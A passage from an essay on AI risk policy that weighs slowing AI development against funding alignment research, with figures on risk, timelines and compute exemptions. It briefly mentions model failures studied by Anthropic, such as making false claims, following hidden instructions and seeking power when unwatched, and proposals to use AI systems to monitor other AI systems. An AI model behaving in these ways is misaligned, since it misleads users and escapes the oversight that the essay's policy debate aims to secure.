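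The difficulty of alignment determines whether either policy is good enough, though not which of the two is better in the table. If f is 5 percent, even both together leave a risk of at least 18 percent, so someone who believes f is that low has reason to prefer a prohibition. Reducing the risk to 1 percent would take about 13 years if f is 25 percent and 72 years if it is 5 percent. A prohibition with a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 67 percent chance of lasting 13 years, but only an 11 percent chance of lasting 72.

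Beliefs about timing have shifted quickly. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He considers data from METR and Anthropic consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled its pace over the past 6 to 12 months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence of a natural slowdown in the next four years. Zvi takes the danger in 2027 seriously but thinks people have revised their forecasts too much. He advises them to also prepare for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. A government that is unsure about timing could fund research now, which is useful either way, and prepare the means to slow AI development.

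Even companies that favour restraint don't want to slow down first, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes the plan depend on how much cooperation is available. Enough political will for a strong international agreement could allow a slowdown of about ten years and a huge investment in safety. With less will, the US government might protect a lead that gave American developers one to three years for safety work. With less still, a single leading company might use its own lead of some months for that work. With the least cooperation, a small group of worried employees has to find precautions easy enough for an unenthusiastic company to accept.

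On this approach, one person can rank a treaty first for diplomats and cheap monitoring first for engineers, because the two policies prepare for different circumstances. Political will can also rise suddenly. Wiblin thinks a more shocking accident could make people 10 or 100 times more willing to act, so he wants experts to draft strong laws in advance. He expects the public to demand a ban on superintelligence at that point, whatever the specialists prefer.

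### Whether alignment research speeds up the race

Critics of alignment research point out that a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano helped invent it, and it became a key technique behind ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he replied that the method had sped up AI only modestly, because developers had other techniques that worked nearly as well.

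The charge that alignment research speeds up AI development applies more to some research than to others. Of the ten failures in Anthropic's study, some are ones customers would gladly pay to reduce, such as making false claims or following hidden instructions. Customers have less reason to pay for proof that a model would not seek power when nobody is watching. Public funders can reduce the acceleration by supporting the second kind of work and leaving the first to companies. If they funded neither, companies would still fix the faults that cost them sales.

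### An exemption that undoes a slowdown

Most plans for slowing down allow safety research to continue, so developers may relabel other work as safety research. Suppose a law limits capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute, and the company spends another 40 percent on exempt safety work. If a quarter of the exempt work also makes models more capable, the company is using 25 percent of its compute to advance capabilities, two thirds more than the limit.

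Anthropic's study shows that safety research can be hard to separate from capabilities research. Its agents propose training methods, test them on safety benchmarks and build on the best. A developer could replace those benchmarks with tests of programming skill and use much the same software to improve capabilities. Anthropic has published the software.

A regulator could cap the compute for alignment research exempt from a slowdown, require developers to register each project's purpose beforehand, and forbid them to use the resulting models in capabilities research until the slowdown ends. Embedded evaluators could check the developers' records. Researchers would still remember ideas that could advance capabilities, and rules strict enough to prevent every such by-product would also stop much of the alignment research. A small speedup in capabilities is probably worth accepting if the safety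 work reduces the risk by more than the lost time increases it.

### Competition for money, people and access

Alignment research and policy work both draw on a limited supply of money and skilled people. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that when it changed direction, it did not know whether the funders of its alignment research would also fund policy work. It also thought the new strategy might attract more support, because the basic case for it is simpler and less technical. Much of the labour is not interchangeable, since a good mathematician may be a poor lobbyist. But the two fields compete for people who understand both AI and government, whom testing institutes need most.

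Automation could ease this shortage. If agents can handle problems with clear benchmarks for a few dollars an hour, experienced researchers can spend more time on problems without benchmarks, or on checking evidence for regulators. But researchers would then depend even more on developers, because the best agents run on the developers' models.

This dependence creates a conflict of interest. A developer that wants to avoid regulation can cut off a critic's access, offer the critic a job or decide which results are published. Researchers inside a company can also see what outsiders cannot, as Anthropic's experiment on an early copy of Opus 4.8 illustrates. Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board did not stop him from calling for a slowdown. Publicly funded computing, a legal right of access and whistleblower protection would let more researchers criticise a company without losing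 the means to study its models.

### Where each approach needs the other

An alignment-first plan needs prevention policies when capabilities advance faster than researchers can check them. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and he wants aligned systems to stay ahead of unaligned ones. Zvi observes in *Being Against Handoverism* that even this gradual approach requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. The post also reports that Apollo Research wants developers to tell the government how much of their AI research they have automated, so that officials could see whether people were losing their role in the research.

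Prevention policies depend on alignment research as soon as a government has to decide whether to let a developer continue. Without better tests, the government must either trust the developer or refuse everyone, and it would have no safe way to end a halt. In the example with f at 5 percent, doubling the research would bring the risk down to 1 percent in 36 years instead of 72. Even a government that intended never to permit superintelligence would need some of this research, because companies and the public would keep using existing models.
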